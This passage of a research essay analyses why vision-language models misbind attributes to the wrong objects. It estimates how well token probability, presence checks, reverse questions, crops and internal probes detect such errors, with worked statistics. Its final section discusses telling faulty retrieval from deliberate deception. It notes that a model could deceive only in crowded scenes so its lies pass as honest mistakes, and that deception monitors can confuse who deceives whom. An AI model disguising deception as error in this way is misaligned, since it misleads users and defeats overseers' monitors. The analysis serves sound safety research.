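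*GLSim* (2025) compares other types of error in captions. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token probability had an AUROC of 0.59 for detecting invented objects, 0.57 for wrong attributes and 0.55 for wrong relations, so the wrong words were nearly as probable as the right ones. The attribute and relation figures come from captions of 500 photographs, and GPT-4o judged which statements were false. A wrong attribute could be a misread colour, an invented one or the colour of a neighbouring object, so even these results don't isolate misbinding.

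### Two predictions

A model's confidence in a misbinding should depend on how the misbinding arises. Suppose again that the left car is red, the right car is blue, and the model calls the left car blue.

If a question is about the left car but the model cleanly selects the position of the car on the right and retrieves its features, the last text position receives the same kind of vector as it would for a question about the car on the right. "Blue" should then be as probable as a correct answer, so token probability should detect these errors with an AUROC near 0.5. If the position index is blurred, the model retrieves a mixture of both cars' colours, and probability should spread over "red" and "blue", with little left for colours that neither car has.

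The second prediction may not hold, because the softmax can turn a small lead in raw score into a large lead in probability. Suppose a vector containing only red gives "red" a raw-score lead of 20 over "blue". A mixture of 55% blue and 45% red would then give "blue" a lead of 2, which makes its probability 88% if only those two words compete. If the pure vector gave a lead of 5, the same mixture would make "blue" only 62% probable. A blurred index can produce a confident error if the later layers separate colours sharply enough.

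Repeated sampling could add information if the model reasons before it answers, because it may select the left car in one attempt and the right car in another. With a one-word answer, the model makes the same internal selection every time, since nothing random happens before it draws the word. If the model gives its answer high probability within each attempt but the answers differ between attempts, that would suggest that its selection is unstable but that it fetches the selected car's features cleanly.

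The caption results fit the first prediction, since wrong attributes were nearly as probable as right ones. But token probability was almost as poor at detecting invented objects as wrong attributes, and a model can't have fetched an invented object from a neighbour. The measure seems weak on this model in general, so we can conclude little about clean fetching from this result.

The two-image experiment by Park and colleagues fits the second prediction better, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B's probabilities for the right, wrong and merged captions all moved close to one third. However, an inability to judge the captions would produce the same result, and the strength of the effect varied in larger models. In the text-only test by Karim and colleagues, the correct word was on average about a sixth as probable as the leading alternative. The words seem to compete, with one usually ending up clearly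 more probable, so such an error could be fairly confident and still leave some probability on the right answer.

Researchers could test both predictions with open models and the InstaBind-Lite photographs. For each misbinding, they would record the probabilities of the correct colour, the neighbour's colour and a colour absent from the group, then compare them with the probabilities when the model answers similar questions correctly. If a blurred index caused the error, the correct colour should usually be the second most probable. If the model cleanly fetched the neighbour's colour, the correct colour should be no more probable than an absent one.

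### What a presence check lets through

A common safeguard is to check whether the content of an answer appears in the image. Like the word-by-word check described earlier, it misses misbindings, because the misattributed feature does appear in the image, on a different object. On InstaBind-Lite, about 81.5% of Qwen3-VL-Plus's answers are right, 9.3% fit another object in the group and 7.5% fit none. The check would miss the errors in the 9.3% group. The remaining answers fall outside these categories.

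A perfect check for answers of the last kind would remove all 7.5 of them and nothing else. Of the 92.5 answers left, 9.3, or one in ten, would be misbindings, which the check can't detect. The overall error rate would fall from 18.5% to about 12%, but misbinding's share of the errors would rise from half to 85%.

Even this overstates how well the check would work. A real check would cover the whole photograph, so it would also pass a colour taken from a van behind the cars. It could verify little in an answer such as "on the left", since every row has a left side.

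### Asking again

One way to expose a misbinding is to ask about it in both directions. If the model says the left car is blue, the user can ask where the blue car is. The answer "on the right" would contradict the first answer. The check misses the error if the model has consistently swapped the two cars' colors, because it will then answer "on the left".

The published totals allow a rough estimate for Qwen3-VL-Plus. It answered 74% of the colour questions correctly and misbound 9%, and its accuracy on the other two levels, which include the questions about position, works out at about 87%. If errors in the two answers are independent, the reverse question would expose about 8 of the 9 misbindings in 100 colour questions. It would also contradict about 9 of the 74 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 13%. The check would catch fewer errors if the same confusion affects both answers, which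 it may. InstaBind-Lite includes both questions for every object, so this could be measured directly.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, tested a related check for spatial claims. After a model has answered whether the dog is left of the cat, the method also asks whether the dog is right of the cat. For each question q it computes

m(q) = log p(yes) − log p(no),

and for a "yes" answer it subtracts the opposite claim's margin from the original one's. Suppose the model gives "left" a 90% chance of "yes". If it gives "right" 10%, the difference is 4.4. If it gives "right" 80%, the difference is only 0.8, which suggests that the model tends to say "yes" to anything.

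The filter was set to accept about 80% of answers. The table shows how often the model wrongly answered "yes" to the false claims that remained in VSR, a set of statements about photographs.

| Model | Filter by confidence | Filter by RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.5% | 54.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.6% | 80.2% |

The gains are largest for the two models that answer "yes" far too often, but even with the filter, their error rates are much too high for them to be trustworthy. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the accuracy of the accepted answers didn't improve (85.3%, compared with 85.6% for confidence alone). The method also has the same weakness as the reverse question. If a model has cleanly swapped the dog and the cat, it will answer "yes" to one claim and "no" to the other, and its wrong answer will look well supported.

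Asking the question again on a crop removes the rival objects, but someone has to choose the crop. The crop tests used boxes drawn in advance around the correct object. If the model chooses the box and selects the wrong car, the second answer will confirm the error. The check can also raise false alarms. Qwen3-VL-Plus was right on 74.2% of the full photographs and 71.8% of the crops, so the crop fails to confirm between 3% and 38% of its right answers on the full photographs. Comparing the two answers to each question would give the exact figure and show how many misbindings the crop corrects.

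If the model has to give coordinates, the user can check them separately from the answer. When the question is about the car on the left and the model marks the one on the right, a person or an object detector can see the selection error without knowing either car's colour. This check would miss a pairing error, because the coordinates would be correct and only the colour wrong. No one seems to have measured how often the check catches misbindings or raises false alarms. Coordinates written after the answer may also be weak evidence of which part of the image the model used.

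A model's written reasoning can also help reveal a wrong answer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured what share of the attributes mentioned in the reasoning belonged to distractor objects. Accuracy stayed above 97% when the share was below 20%, and fell almost to zero when it exceeded half. Blocking attention to those attributes changed accuracy a lot, so they seem to influence the answer. But the researchers knew which attributes belonged to which object, and a monitor without that knowledge would have to solve the binding problem itself.

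### Reading the internal state

Some detectors examine the model's internal vectors instead of asking another question. GLSim scores a word partly by how similar its vector is to those of the image patches that match it best. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict an error before the model writes anything. They used 10,000 questions and eight open models, and the probes worked best on the vector at the end of the question.

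AUROC doesn't directly give a false-alarm rate, but we can estimate one by assuming that the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The percentages below are the estimated share of right answers a detector would flag if set to catch 80% of errors.

| Detector | Invented or wrong object | Wrong attribute | Wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.59 (70%) | 0.57 (72%) | 0.55 (75%) |
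| GLSim, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.76 (44%) | 0.74 (47%) | 0.69 (56%) |
| HALP, mean of eight models | 0.88 (21%) | 0.80 (36%) | 0.71 (53%) |

Both internal methods do better than token probability, and both do worst on relations. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the first two concern words in captions and the last concerns answers to questions. HALP's first two columns may also be swapped. Kogilathota and colleagues say that 34.9% of their questions are about objects and 16.2% are about attributes, but they switch the two figures in their table of error rates.

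Even the better figures imply many false alarms. If a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 worked equally well on misbindings, it would catch about 7 of the 9 misbindings Qwen3-VL-Plus makes per 100 answers, but it would also flag about 29 correct answers.

Detectors may work less well on binding errors, because several of them in effect use the model's internal signals to check whether something is present anywhere in the image. Internal confidence, one of the methods GLSim is compared with, scores a word by the highest probability that any image patch gives it. If the model calls the left car blue when only the right car is blue, the right car's patches strongly support "blue", so the detector should miss the error. GLSim's patch comparison has the same weakness, though GLSim also uses the context of the prompt. Restricting such scores to the patches of the car in question might help, if the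 system could locate that car reliably.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of invented objects in captions in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, and found two further reasons for caution. A rule that used only how late a word appeared in the caption had an AUROC of 0.83 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, matching the best internal method. When they told the model to describe small objects first, two methods that depend heavily on word position fell close to chance.

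They also replaced each photograph with a plain grey image to see whether the model still produced the false word. Internal methods beat output probabilities at detecting errors that persisted with the grey image, but had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the photograph. A colour copied from a neighbouring car depends on the photograph almost by definition. If the result for invented objects also holds for misbindings, internal methods will lose much of their advantage in detecting them.

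### Decoding who has what

A detector designed for misbinding would recover whole facts, such as "the left car is red", and compare them with the answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this for text. Given a passage in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, their probes first identify the names and jobs from the vectors at individual words. The method then compares the vectors within a "binding subspace", a set of directions in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". It joins the matching pairs into statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

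The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In three settings where the models gave unfaithful answers (prompt injections, backdoor attacks and gender bias), the decoded facts remained faithful to the text. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another binding subspace and suggests using it for the same kind of monitoring.

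There seems to be no version for images yet. One could read colours and shapes from the visual tokens and use position IDs to join them. Such a monitor could catch an error where the encoder paired red with the left car but the backbone retrieved blue. It would miss errors already present in the visual tokens, and crowded scenes may blur the position signal it needs. Its false-alarm rate would depend on how often the probes paired features wrongly when the model was right.

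A monitor's accuracy can also depend on which part of the model's internal state it reads. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied the verbalizable workspace, a small part of a language model's internal state that researchers can translate into words. They gave three text models sentences about, for example, a doctor treating someone, and tested whether probes could identify who did what to whom. Probes on the full internal state were almost perfect, but probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads only the workspace could therefore list the right concepts and still miss how they fit together. For our photograph, the equivalent would be a list containing "red", "blue", "left" and "right".

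### Faulty retrieval or deception

A model that calls a red car blue has made a false report, but it has deceived someone only if it gave that answer in order to create a false belief. The error can also occur without that aim, because an attention head can retrieve information from the wrong image patches even if the rest of the model works towards a correct answer.

A probe that finds the right colour inside the model can't, on its own, distinguish a binding error from an attempt to mislead. It could read "red" when the backbone fetched the wrong car's colour, and also when the model used "red" to choose a misleading answer. The gender-bias results from Feng and colleagues show the same difficulty, because a model can encode what a text says and still answer with a stereotype, without any apparent aim to mislead. Asking the model about its motives is also unreliable. *Still no lie detector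 for LLMs* treats unreliable self-reports as an obstacle to finding out what a language model believes, and argues that whether such models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

Experiments that vary the scene and the model's incentives separately would be more informative. For example, a prompt could give the model an incentive to make the user think that the left car is blue.

| Change | If retrieval is faulty | If the model is deceiving |
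|---|---|---|
| Remove the right car | The error should become rarer | The model may still say "blue" |
| Exchange the two cars' colours | The error should change to "red" | The model should still say "blue", which is now true |
| Remove the reason to mislead | The error should remain | The error should become rarer |
| Correct the internal position index | The answer should often become "red" | The answer may stay "blue" |

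No single row is decisive. An incentive written into the prompt could make "blue" more likely just by mentioning it, so the control prompt should mention the colour without giving the model a reason to prefer it. A model could also deceive only in crowded scenes, where a false answer would look like an honest mistake. But if errors depend on neighbouring objects, increase with shared features and don't change with incentives, faulty retrieval explains them without assuming the model has an aim.

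Monitors for deception can also make binding errors. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. A monitor that detects these concepts but not who is deceiving whom could confuse the two.
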